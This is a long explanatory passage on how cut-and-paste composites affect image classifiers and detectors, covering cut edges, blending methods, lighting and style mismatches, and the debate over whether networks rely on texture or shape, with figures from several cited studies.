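Pasting could still contribute to the decline if the edges were more visible at greater distances. Bersch and colleagues therefore measured the jumps in brightness and colour across the outlines in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Allowing for these jumps barely changed the typical decline, from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 places in the ranking. They can't rule out every visual mismatch between a particular object and a particular scene. They also warn against counting the difference between the original photographs and the nearest composites as part of the decline, because it may include losses from resizing, pasting and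 imperfect filling.

"Distance" here depends more on how alike things look to a classifier than on how related they are in meaning. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts compiled by linguists, accuracy changed with distance in a different way. On a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as the object became less related, contrary to the general trend. These backgrounds were more often scenes such as rooms and streets than natural landscapes.

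A background can raise or lower the same network's accuracy compared with plain black. The ResNet-50 trained on the large nine-class set scored 84.1% on objects against black, 89.9% against backgrounds from the same class, and 75.6% against random backgrounds.

As a control, Zlotnikov and colleagues tested detectors on plain-coloured backgrounds. On average, the detectors missed 13% more objects than in the original photographs, a much smaller rise than on the new natural backgrounds. A plain colour exposes the object's whole outline and removes all context, so these two changes are probably not enough to explain the larger rise. The comparison is rough, because the researchers tested the natural backgrounds only on photographs with a single object, from 30 categories. However, they found a similar pattern of misses in unedited photographs.

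### Where the object gets lost

Bersch and colleagues also examined a transformer, ViT-B/16, to see whether it had failed to detect the object or had detected it and then lost it. They translated the network's internal values for each patch of the picture into a label. In some errors, many patches had the correct label but the network's final answer was wrong. The correct label was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. However, most of the extra errors at greater distances were of another kind, in which few patches had the correct label.

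Information about the background also spreads through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pictures with a misleading cue, such as water behind a land bird, and on matching pictures without it. At one layer, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the matching picture. This swap undid most of the cue's effect on the answer in early layers. It usually didn't past roughly 60% of the network's depth, and by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Blanking out the background late in the network may therefore fail to remove its influence.

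### Eight objects on eight backgrounds

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asked whether some combinations of object and background are hard for classifiers in general. Li cut out 100 objects of each of eight kinds from COCO photographs, and took 100 square crops of each of eight kinds of background. At least 90% of each crop shows a single material, such as grass. Li pasted each object once onto every kind of background, always in the centre, at the same size and without changing any colours. This gives 64 combinations with 100 composites each.

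The 40 classifiers range from 63.1% to 88.9% in accuracy on ImageNet. For each picture, Li added up the probabilities a classifier gave to the ImageNet labels for each kind of object, and counted the kind with the highest total as the classifier's answer. There were eight kinds, so a random guess would be right one time in eight.

Each object also appears on flat grey. The table gives the change in accuracy from grey to each background, in percentage points, averaged over 20 of the classifiers.

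| | Sky | Tree | Concrete wall | Grass | Snow | Sea | Building | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −12.1 | −13.3 | −21.0 | −18.9 | −12.2 | −9.4 | −14.6 | −12.1 |
| Bus | −6.4 | −3.7 | −16.0 | −13.3 | −4.1 | −9.7 | −13.9 | −6.0 |
| Dog | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.1 | 0.2 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −2.3 | −14.8 | −18.9 | −10.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −14.1 | −2.0 | −23.9 | −20.3 | −23.7 | −13.5 | −8.0 |
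| Airplane | −5.5 | −39.4 | −26.9 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 | −4.2 |
| Horse | −3.5 | −0.8 | −14.5 | −9.0 | −10.7 | −8.6 | −13.8 | −2.9 |
| Train | −2.1 | −3.3 | 1.0 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | 1.3 | −1.8 |

A real background lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average. Accuracy on airplanes fell by 51 points against buildings but only 4 to 6 against clouds and sky, even though the cut-outs and their masks were the same. The edge may still contribute to this difference, because many of the airplanes came from photographs of the sky, and a thin fringe of old sky is much easier to see against a building than against more sky.

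Rarity doesn't explain the pattern well. A building appears in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, while the sea appears in only 2% of its truck photographs. But an airplane at an airport with a terminal in the distance looks quite different from one with only a building behind it. The scoring may also help explain why dogs lost almost nothing on any background, since Li counted 118 ImageNet labels as dogs and only one as an airplane. Yet horses and trains also have only one label each, and they lost far less than airplanes.

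Li then searched for the pairing of objects and backgrounds that lowers accuracy the most, with each object on a different background. There are 8! = 40,320 such pairings, and the hardest of so many could be hard only for particular classifiers or photographs. Li therefore used half of the classifiers to find the pairing and tested it on the other half with 1,600 new photographs. The resulting pairing puts cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on the sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees.

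On the new photographs, accuracy averaged 50.3% over 200 random pairings of objects and backgrounds. It was 43.7% on the hardest pairing and 57.7% on the easiest. All pairings use the same objects and background crops and differ only in which object goes on which background, so the 14-point gap is an unusually clean measure of the background's effect.

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for 4.6 points of the 6.6-point accuracy gap between the random pairings and the hardest one. When Li repeated the search without those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by about 3 points, too little to count as a transferable effect under the rule Li had set. So the result mostly concerns a few very hard combinations.

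Classifiers trained on more data lost less. On the hardest pairing, the five test classifiers trained on more than the standard ImageNet set lost 4.6 points relative to the average of all 64 combinations, while the other 15 lost 7.2. On a third set of photographs, the figures were 3.5 and 7.7. But the extra data may not be the cause, because the five are also among the most accurate, and accurate classifiers generally lost less. FocalNet-B, trained on ImageNet alone, lost only 1.8 points relative to the random pairings, while the similarly accurate ReXNet-R lost 7.7 despite its extra data, though figures for single classifiers are uncertain.

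### Pasting an object back where it came from

The 50.3% and 43.7% cover only 14 of the 20 test classifiers, because Li left out those that failed a compositing check. For this check, Li pasted each of the 800 objects back over its own surroundings, after cropping and resizing the surroundings once more. A classifier passed if its number of correct answers changed by no more than 8 (1 percentage point). Four of the six that failed got more answers right after the pasting. The exclusions hardly matter for the result, since the hardest pairing lowers accuracy by 6.9 points with all 20 classifiers and 6.6 with the 14.

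The check puts an upper limit on how much the extra resizing and blending arithmetic can have changed a classifier's accuracy. It hardly tests the effect of a visible seam, because both sides of the join come from one photograph. The values F and B in the compositing equation are therefore almost equal, and the result is almost the same whatever α is. The half-covered edge pixel from the earlier example had the value 110 in its source photograph. Pasted back, it becomes 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 110 = 110, so the dark fringe seen on the new background doesn't appear.

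An object pasted back into its own photograph also matches it in light, grain and sharpness, so a classifier can pass the check and still fail on composites because of their seams or lighting.

A net count can also hide changes that cancel out. On the new photographs, one version of ResNet-50 lost 11 correct answers and gained 16 when Li pasted the objects back. Its net change of 5 counts as a pass, but pasting changed its label for 36 of the 800 pictures (4.5%), even though the two versions of each picture should look nearly identical.

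Li tested the edge more directly by altering the masks. Blurring them with a standard deviation of 2 pixels changed the loss from the hardest pairing from 6.5 to 6.2 points. Shrinking them by one pixel, to trim off a thin fringe, changed it from 6.6 to 6.8. Both differences are small enough to be chance. A thin fringe of sky around the airplanes is therefore unlikely to be the main reason this pairing is the hardest, though the trimming would not fully remove a thicker fringe.

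Neither test measures how much a cut edge lowers accuracy, because the edge is present on both the easy and the hard backgrounds. Measuring that would require the accuracy on the original photographs, on grey and with each kind of mask, but Li reports only differences and counts for these. Accuracy on grey can be estimated at about 60%. The test classifiers averaged 49.4% over all 64 combinations of the first photographs, and the other half of the classifiers, which Li had matched for accuracy, did about 11 points better on grey than on real backgrounds. By that estimate, the classifiers misnamed about four in ten objects on plain grey. The cut edge, the missing context, the small size of the objects and the difference between COCO and ImageNet photographs could all have contributed.

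## Cut edges

An object has an outline in every photograph, including the one it was cut from. An elephant's outline, which runs around its ears and trunk, is part of its shape whether the animal stands on grass or on a carpet. A cut edge is any change that cutting and pasting makes along that outline. It depends on the mask, the two photographs and the editor's settings. A perfect edit would preserve the outline without leaving a cut edge.

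The most obvious feature of a cut edge is an abrupt step in colour or brightness, where a lens and sensor would usually spread the change over two or three pixels. The edge may also have a halo, a fringe of old background like the one that caused the dark rim in an earlier example. The outline can be clipped where the mask missed the tip of an ear or cut straight across the hair on a tail.

Sharpness, noise and compression can change across the join too. Shrinking a cut-out to half its width averages every four pixels into one, which roughly halves random noise. A shrunken elephant therefore looks smoother than the grainy room around it. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the faint block pattern in a pasted object rarely lines up with the pattern in its new scene.

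### How a step reaches the features

The subtracting filter described earlier turns the hard edge 60, 60, 200, 200 into 0, 140, 0. If the editor softens the edge to 60, 107, 153, 200, the filter gives 47, 46, 47. Both sets of responses add up to 140 because the scene and the object still differ by the same amount, but the hard edge concentrates that difference at one point.

A network can easily separate the hard edge from the soft one. After applying a filter, most convolutional networks add a learned constant and replace negative results with zero. With a constant of −100, the hard edge gives 0, 40, 0 and the soft edge gives 0, 0, 0, so this filter responds only to the hard edge. A wider filter that subtracts the first pixel in the row from the fourth gives 140 for both. Softening an edge over a few pixels therefore changes the responses of the finest filters but leaves coarser filters'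 responses to the object's shape mostly unchanged.

Photographs contain abrupt steps, for example where a roof meets the sky or around printed letters, so a single strong response is not unusual. They seldom contain an equally abrupt step along an object's entire outline, including fur, moving legs and parts that are out of focus. Later layers may therefore receive combinations of responses that never occurred in training. Dwibedi and colleagues argue that small flaws in the pixels grow into noticeably different features deeper in the network.

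A cut edge can change the features a classifier detects without changing the label it picks. If the edge lowers the score for "elephant" from 12 to 9 and the next-highest label scores 5, the classifier still picks "elephant". The edge could also raise the correct label's score. Showing that edges cause errors requires comparing composites that differ only at the edge.

Making such a pair is difficult because softening can add a halo. The softened row above assumes that the object's pure colour is available just outside the mask, but the source photograph has the old background there. Suppose the old background has the value 20, and the blurred mask has α = 1/3 on the last pixel outside the object. That pixel then becomes 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 60 ≈ 47 instead of 107. The row becomes 60, 47, 153, 200, with a dark line next to the object. *Deep Image Compositing* (2020), a paper on automatic compositing,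 reports that blurring the mask improved the look of the boundary but left halos and over-smoothed outlines.

Zlotnikov and colleagues avoid most of the halo by trimming one pixel off the mask before they blur it. But trimming a pixel from each side also deletes any part of the object that is only two pixels wide, such as the tail of a small elephant.

### Detectors trained on pasted objects

Cut edges could harm recognition in two ways. They could mislead a model trained only on photographs, because nothing like them appeared in its training data. A model trained on composites could also learn to rely on the edges to recognise objects, and then do badly on photographs, where the edges are missing. The evidence for the second effect is much stronger.

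Dwibedi and colleagues wanted to train detectors to find particular products in a kitchen, such as one brand of granola bar. They started with 600 pictures of each product from different viewpoints, used a network to predict the masks, and pasted the cut-outs at random onto photographs of indoor scenes. They then took a Faster R-CNN detector already trained on COCO, trained it further on the composites, and tested it on real kitchen photographs not used in training. All the training sets used the same kinds of rotation, cropping and overlap, and differed only in blending.

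In *DeePaste*, Kassel and Werman (2021) repeated most of this experiment with masks from a different network. They also added their own repair, in which a network fills in the seam. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over eleven products.

| Blending in the training images | 2017 experiment | 2021 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson | 58.4 | 59.2 |
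| Filled-in seam | – | 73.7 |
| All modes mixed | 72.4 | – |
| Same scene repeated under each mode | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Same scene repeated, with filled-in seams as an extra mode | – | 77.8 |

Changing only the blending raised the score on real kitchens by about 8 points in both experiments. Detectors trained on plain pastes must therefore have relied partly on something that the real kitchens lacked, probably the cut edge. But Poisson blending also varies the objects' colour and brightness, which can itself help a detector, so some of the gain may have come from that variation.

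Gaussian blending changes little besides the edge, so it should be the cleanest test of whether cut edges matter. It raised the score by 3 points, but about four fifths of that gain came from one product, a can of Pringles, whose score rose from 38.7 to 65.7. Seven of the eleven products scored lower than with no blending. The gains were more even in the rerun, where eight products scored higher, though the Pringles can again gained the most. Repeating each scene under every blending mode helped more consistently, raising the scores of nine products in the 2017 experiment.

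Using only one kind of blending can leave the shortcut in place. If every pasted object in the training images has a Gaussian edge, that edge marks a pasted object as reliably as a hard edge does. Mixing several kinds of blending makes any one kind of edge a less reliable cue.

Every pasted product has a cut edge, so the edge can reveal where an object is but does little to identify the product. A detector trained on plain pastes still has to learn what a Pringles can looks like to label it correctly. Relying on edges should therefore harm a detector's ability to find objects more than its ability to label them. The published scores can't confirm this, because average precision doesn't separate misses from wrong labels.

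### Why Poisson blending did worse than none

Poisson blending removes the step at the border, but it lowered the score by 7.5 points in the original experiment and 6 in the rerun, probably because it also recolours the rest of the object. *Deep Image Blending* (2019) describes the visible result as background colour that "blends through" the object. Kassel and Werman noticed that Poisson blending often hid large parts of the product.

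Recolouring is especially harmful in this task because packages of similar shape differ mainly in colour and print. The scores for individual products fit this explanation but don't prove it. The score for a packet of rice fell from 57.7 to 20.7, which accounts for nearly half of the total loss, and in the rerun it fell from 61.4 to 29.2. The score for a box of popcorn rose from 59.0 to 73.5, so the effect depends heavily on the product.

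Poisson blending is still useful as one of several blending methods. If a detector also trains on correctly coloured copies of the rice packet, it can learn the packet's normal appearance from those, while the Poisson copies add variety at the edges.

### What repeating the scene teaches

In the repeated version, the same product appears in the same position on the same background several times, once with each kind of blending. The correct box and label are the same in every copy, so training penalises the detector whenever a change in blending changes its answer. This pushes the detector towards features that all the copies share, chiefly those of the product itself.

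When the modes are mixed without repeating scenes, each scene has only one kind of join, so hard edges, for instance, might by chance occur more often on cluttered tables. Repeating each scene with every kind of join rules out such patterns.

Repetition beat mixing by only 1.3 points, 73.7 to 72.4. Where the two experiments used the same single mode or none, their scores differed by 0.7 to 0.9, so a gain of this size could easily be partly due to chance or small differences in set-up. The advantage of varied blending over none is much more certain. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) found the same order with different blurs, with plain pasting worst, any single blur better, and a combination of all the modes best.

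Araya-Martinez and colleagues trained on industrial images containing pasted objects. They list Poisson blending and learned harmonisation as possible fixes, but they tested neither.

### Filling in the seam

Kassel and Werman's method replaces the pixels along the join. They make one copy of the mask a few pixels larger and another a few pixels smaller, then delete everything between the two outlines. An inpainting network, which fills holes in pictures with plausible content, redraws the deleted band. They trained this network on 1,000 pictures, 600 from the background scenes and 400 from the product collection, so that it would learn what both sides of the join normally look like.

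Redrawing the band can remove the step, the halo and small mask errors together, because all of them lie within it. Unlike Poisson blending, it does not change the colours in the middle of the object, so it is a better test of the edge's effect. Redrawing the band without any other blending raised the score from 65.2 to 73.7, almost as high as the 73.9 from repeating each scene under the older blending modes.

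Combining the two approaches gave a score of 77.8. The further gain suggests that a network can still use a filled-in seam as a cue when every training object has one, although the extra variety may have helped for other reasons. Kassel and Werman acknowledge that their pictures are not graphically perfect. They aimed only to make the joins inconspicuous enough for a network to learn the objects.

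Newer inpainting models can repair more than the edge, so they are less suitable for testing the effect of the edge alone. *BOOTPLACE* (2025), a system for placing objects in street scenes, redraws the boundary with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise in steps. The model also generates shadows. If a detector found more objects after the repair, the shadows could be the reason.

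### Networks trained to spot a paste

The clearest sign that networks can learn cut edges comes from training them to do exactly that. Remez, Huang and Brown (2018) used a paste-spotting network to teach a second network to draw masks, without any hand-drawn masks to copy:

1. The mask network receives a picture and a box around an object, and predicts which pixels in the box belong to the object.
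2. The program cuts the object out along this mask and pastes it elsewhere, usually in the same picture.
3. The paste-spotting network receives small patches, some real and some pasted, and learns to classify them.
4. The mask network learns to produce pastes that the other network classifies as real.

If a mask includes a strip of the old road or cuts off a wheel, the car has a visible edge when it is pasted somewhere new. The mask network can therefore improve by drawing more accurate outlines. On COCO, its masks had an average overlap of 0.64 with the hand-drawn ones, compared with 0.57 for marking the whole box as object and 0.70 for the same kind of network trained on hand-drawn masks.

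The exceptions show what the paste-spotting network responded to. When an airplane is moved from one patch of blue sky to another, a strip of old sky around it leaves no visible edge, so training does little to make the mask network exclude the strip. Its airplane masks were worse than those of a competing method, with an overlap of 0.48 against 0.55. Its car masks sometimes included the shadow underneath, because a car pasted without its shadow looks less real.

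Sharpness mattered as well. In their final version, Remez and colleagues shrank both pictures to the resolution of the mask before pasting. When they pasted at twice that resolution instead, the mask network classified 66% of pixels correctly, rather than 71%. They suspect that the coarser mask introduced a slight blur, and that the paste-spotting network relied on this blur rather than on errors in the outline.

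Deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that score a picture of a face as genuine or manipulated, offer even more direct evidence of the shortcut. Many of the manipulated faces in their training data were made by software that generated a new face and blended it into a real picture. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) tested whether these classifiers depend more on the join between the new face and the picture than on traces left by the software.

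The researchers took genuine videos, cut out the face in each frame, brightened it and pasted it back in the same place. No generator had altered the faces. In other frames they brightened the whole picture, so that brightness alone couldn't separate the two groups. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random manipulated picture a higher score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

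GenD, a leading classifier, reached an AUROC above 96% when a face with a hard edge was only 10% brighter, a change that raises a pixel value of 150 to 165. When the mask was heavily blurred, the face had to be about 60% brighter to produce a similar result. GenD was therefore far more sensitive to the step in brightness at the edge than to the overall mismatch. FS-VFM, another classifier, reacted much less to either, so models trained on these pictures differ in how much they depend on the join.

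Yermakov and colleagues then changed the training data. They added genuine faces blended with slightly altered copies of themselves, so that the pictures had a join but no generated content. Labelling these pictures "genuine" made the join a less reliable sign of manipulation, and the average AUROC across the test collections fell from 89.3% to 82.8%. Labelling them "fake" raised the average to 91.1%. The classifier clearly used the join, though it must also have learned other cues, since 82.8% is far above guessing.

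The shortcut may well be stronger in a collection of pasted faces than in object detection, because the join around a face predicts the label itself, while the join around a cereal box only helps to locate the box.

### Models trained only on photographs

None of these experiments tests the kind of model that fails on the elephant in the living room, which learned from ordinary photographs and has no reason to look for cut edges. Zlotnikov and colleagues came closest. They put 1,079 objects on 30 backgrounds each and repeated the test with five versions of the blending:

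| Version | Mask trimmed by | Mask blurred over | Object's brightness matched | Object itself blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paste | – | – | No | No |
| Trimmed | 1 pixel | – | No | No |
| Softened | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | No | No |
| Standard | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | Up to 15% | Slightly |
| Strong | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | Up to 30% | More |

The detectors missed more objects on unsuitable backgrounds in all five versions, so a hard edge isn't necessary for these failures. This fits with the small effect Li found when blurring or trimming the masks in a test of classifiers. But Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that the losses varied with the strength of the blending, and they present the comparison only as curves. The first three versions change only the edge, so a score for each would show how much the edge contributes to the losses. The last two also change the brightness and sharpness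 of the whole object.

Other artificial edits can mislead a network that has never encountered them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50 network on them. When randomly chosen squares covered half of each picture, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Many answers changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first, so the loss of useful pixels can't be the whole explanation.

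Training on pictures with missing squares greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that it arose largely because such pictures were unfamiliar. A transformer was also much less affected when Jain and colleagues removed the squares from its input instead of painting them black. Removing patches does not help with a composite, because the patches along the join also contain the object's outline.

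Black squares are a much cruder edit than a cut edge, and a grid of them looks a bit like a crossword. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that cut edges mislead ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ordinary classifiers' accuracy on identical composites with hard and softened edges. Such a comparison would need a control, because softening also destroys fine detail such as fur. The experimenter could blur a narrow band along the object's outline in the finished composite, then blur the same band in the original photograph. If this raised accuracy on the composites by 3 points and lowered it on the originals by 1, the abrupt step would be reducing accuracy on the composites by roughly 4 points.

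## Mismatched lighting and mismatched style

A pasted object can have a perfect edge and still have the lighting and style of another photograph. These mismatches affect the whole object, so trimming the mask or softening the join does little to correct them.

A lighting mismatch can involve the direction, intensity or colour of the light, as with a bluish elephant under yellow bulbs. It also includes missing shadows, whether the cast shadow across the floor or the contact shadow, a narrow dark strip where the elephant's feet meet the carpet and block the light.

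A style mismatch can involve sharpness, grain or texture, which is the fine surface pattern of things like fur, bark or brushstrokes. Texture differs most obviously when someone pastes a drawing into a photograph.

### Unfamiliar objects and inconsistent objects

A mismatched object can be unfamiliar, meaning its light or style is rare in the model's training images, or inconsistent, meaning its light or style differs from that of the scene around it. A car photographed at midnight may be unfamiliar to a detector trained mostly on daylight pictures, but its lighting is consistent with the scene because the same lamps light the car and the street.

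Any photograph can show an unfamiliar object, but only composites contain objects whose lighting or style is inconsistent with the rest of the image. A camera flash can come close to this effect by lighting a person brightly and leaving the street behind them dark.

| Composite | Unfamiliar object? | Inconsistent with its scene? |
|---|---|---|
| Car from one night photograph in another night scene | Yes, if the training images mostly show daylight | A little, if the lamps differ in colour or direction |
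| Daylit car in a night scene | No | Yes |
| Cartoon dog in a photograph | Yes, if the training images are mostly photographs | Yes |
| Photographed dog in a cartoon | No | Yes |
| Correctly lit object without a shadow | No | Yes, but only outside the mask |

Suppose a detector misses a car that was photographed at night and pasted into another night scene. If it also misses the car in the original photograph, darkness is a more likely cause than pasting. The experimenter can then paste a daylight picture of the same car into the same night scene, so that the car's lighting is more familiar but matches the scene less well. If the detector finds the daylight car more often, unfamiliar lighting hurt detection more than mismatched lighting in this case.

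A missing shadow is a subtler inconsistency because the object's own pixels are all correct. Many objects in photographs have no visible shadow, such as birds in flight or anything under an overcast sky, so a model could detect the inconsistency only by comparing the object with neighbours that have shadows. A missing contact shadow could also hurt recognition more directly, by making it harder to tell a grey foot from a grey carpet.

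The cartoon dog is both unfamiliar and inconsistent, so a single failure can't show which of the two mattered. Separating them takes four kinds of composite. The accuracies here are invented:

| | Pasted into a new photograph | Pasted into a new drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed dog | 85% | 70% |
| Drawn dog | 55% | 60% |

The average is 72.5% for the two consistent combinations and 62.5% for the two inconsistent ones, so inconsistency lowers the score by 10 points. Each average includes both kinds of dog and both kinds of scene, so a general difficulty with drawings cancels out. Drawn dogs score 20 points lower than photographed dogs on average. In a photographed scene, the 30-point gap between photographed and drawn dogs therefore consists of 20 points from the unfamiliar style and 10 from the inconsistency.

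Inconsistent lighting or style may make an object harder to recognise, even though training on ordinary photographs doesn't require a model to check whether two objects share a light source. The model's features for an object also depend on the surroundings, so an inconsistent scene can produce combinations of features that never occurred in training.

### Experiments that change only the light

Rendered objects make the cleanest tests of lighting, because software can move a lamp without changing anything else. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered 3D models from 11 categories, each under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting, to produce about half a million pictures. Every scene had one to four lamps, each defined by 11 numbers for its position, target, size and colour. All objects had the same plain material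 and the background never changed, so a network could not use texture or context to identify the object.

Madan and colleagues trained several networks on these pictures and tested them on new ones with camera and lamp settings from the same range. ResNet18, a small convolutional network, classified 75% of the new pictures correctly, and ViT, a vision transformer, classified 58% correctly. Madan and colleagues then took pictures that a network had classified correctly and searched nearby lamp settings for one that made it misclassify the object. In a separate search, they changed only the camera.

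| Network | Errors found by changing the light | Errors found by changing the camera |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 42% | 71% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 36% | 58% |
| Anti-aliased network | 40% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 25% | 53% |
| ViT | 65% | 85% |
| DeiT | 51% | 85% |
| DeiT, distilled | 55% | 86% |

Out of 100 new pictures, ResNet18 gets about 75 right, and for about 31 of those the search finds a similar picture that it gets wrong. The changes were small, averaging 6.5% of the lamps' range and 1.8% of the camera's for ResNet18. These networks were thus more sensitive to viewpoint than to light.

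The 42% comes from a search for failures, so it is weak evidence of how often a random change of light causes one. Madan and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the camera and lighting conditions of the pictures that the networks got wrong. The plain material probably made light matter more than it does in photographs, because shading was almost the only detail inside the outline. In a photograph of an elephant, a network can also use the wrinkles in the skin.

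This experiment tested the effect of the object's own lighting, not whether that lighting matched the scene, because the constant background contained nothing that could conflict with it. It was also only a mild test of unfamiliar lighting, since all the lamp settings came from the range used in training. More unusual lighting could well do more harm.

The transformers did worse than the convolutional networks, but they were also less accurate to begin with, and the search may find errors more easily in a weaker network. On the natural photographs in *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), which each differ from the training images in one respect, such as texture, context or weather, both designs lost about the same amount of accuracy.

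Other rendered tests vary the lighting without measuring its effect. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) describes 92 objects under 27 lighting environments, from dark to overexposed. The lighting adds variety, but the tests change other factors, such as the object's pose, its size and how much of it another object hides.

To test the effect of mismatched lighting, an experimenter would have to change the light on either the object or the scene and keep the other fixed. The rendered pairs in *A Bridge from Paste to Place* differ in this way.

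Yermakov and colleagues found that the deepfake detector GenD needed a large difference in brightness to pick out pasted faces when there was no abrupt edge. An object recogniser isn't trained to spot manipulated pictures, so it may be even less sensitive to such differences. But a mismatch too small for GenD to call a picture fake could still lower a recogniser's score for "elephant".

### What shading contributes

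Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, compared images with shading to images with none. They rendered 100 3D models in white on a black background, from 12 angles, and covered each with textures from different kinds of object, such as an elephant with the pattern of a butterfly's wing. In the shaded version, they multiplied the texture by the brightness of the white model at each pixel. If the elephant's belly is at 30% of full brightness and the wing pattern has a value of 200, the pixel becomes 60. In the flat version it stays at 200, and only the outline shows the elephant's shape.

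Across five networks, shading raised the average share of pictures classified by shape from 35% to 46% and lowered the average share classified by texture from 27% to 19%. People told to name the shape improved less, from 87% to 92%, because they already did very well with the outline alone.

Shading also helped people and networks in different cases. It made no significant difference to people when the object faced them or stood in profile, but raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% when it faced away. The networks gained more from shading at the usual viewpoints (12 points) than at the unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, whereas networks treat it as one more surface pattern.

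If they are right, a network doesn't estimate where the light comes from, so an elephant lit from the wrong side of the room shouldn't be much harder to recognise. Wrong lighting would matter only where it makes the shading unfamiliar, for example when a lamp on the floor lights the belly and leaves the back dark. The evidence is indirect, because the black backgrounds contained no lamps or shadows that could conflict with the lighting on the object.

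### The dispute over texture and shape

The effect of a style mismatch should depend on which features a recogniser uses. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) challenged many researchers' assumption that these networks recognise whole shapes, much as people seem to. They showed the network VGG-19 silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network ranked the shape's label first for only 5 of them, and 209th on average. Shape had more influence for artefacts than for animals.

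Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2019. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a second. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant and an airplane filled with clock faces. People nearly always identified the pictures by shape, while four classifiers tended to go by texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have a texture bias.

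Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the method. First, the supposed textures also contain shapes, since a clock face is itself a recognisable object. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network much more evidence for the texture's label. Third, the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

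Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. This leaves many parts, such as an ear or a wheel, in one piece.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which cuts up most of the parts too.
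- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths fur but largely preserves outlines.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
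|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The second column is the best evidence against a pure texture bias. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square untouched, so a network that relied only on texture should lose little accuracy. But the ResNet-50 with basic training kept barely a quarter of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The results for CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, were closest to people's.

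Comparing the columns to each other is less reliable, because the edits differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure. If the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape, the third column would probably be lower. Shuffling also creates new straight edges between the squares, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could themselves affect a network.

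Kayyam (2026) defends the older view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that purely feed-forward convolutional networks remain texture-biased because of their design, that more data won't change this, and that much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. One result from Cutler and colleagues fits this argument. Training a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, which should teach it to ignore texture, lowered its texture bias on flat shapes only from 44% to 42%.

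Other results are harder to explain by design. The two ResNet-50s in the table share a design, yet one kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other when local shape was missing. Among the networks that Cutler and colleagues tested, the least and the most texture-biased were both transformers. When they retrained only the last layer of the less biased one to name shapes, its accuracy on shaded objects rose from 62% to 97.7%. Its earlier layers must already have extracted the shape, and its original final layer had given it too little weight. These results don't prove that a convolutional network can learn to use overall shape as people do, which is the harder part of Kayyam's claim.

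A much larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. A team led by Biyu He of New York University, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. As the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some pictures were black silhouettes and some showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Others consisted of many small objects side by side, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and all of them did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue to the object.

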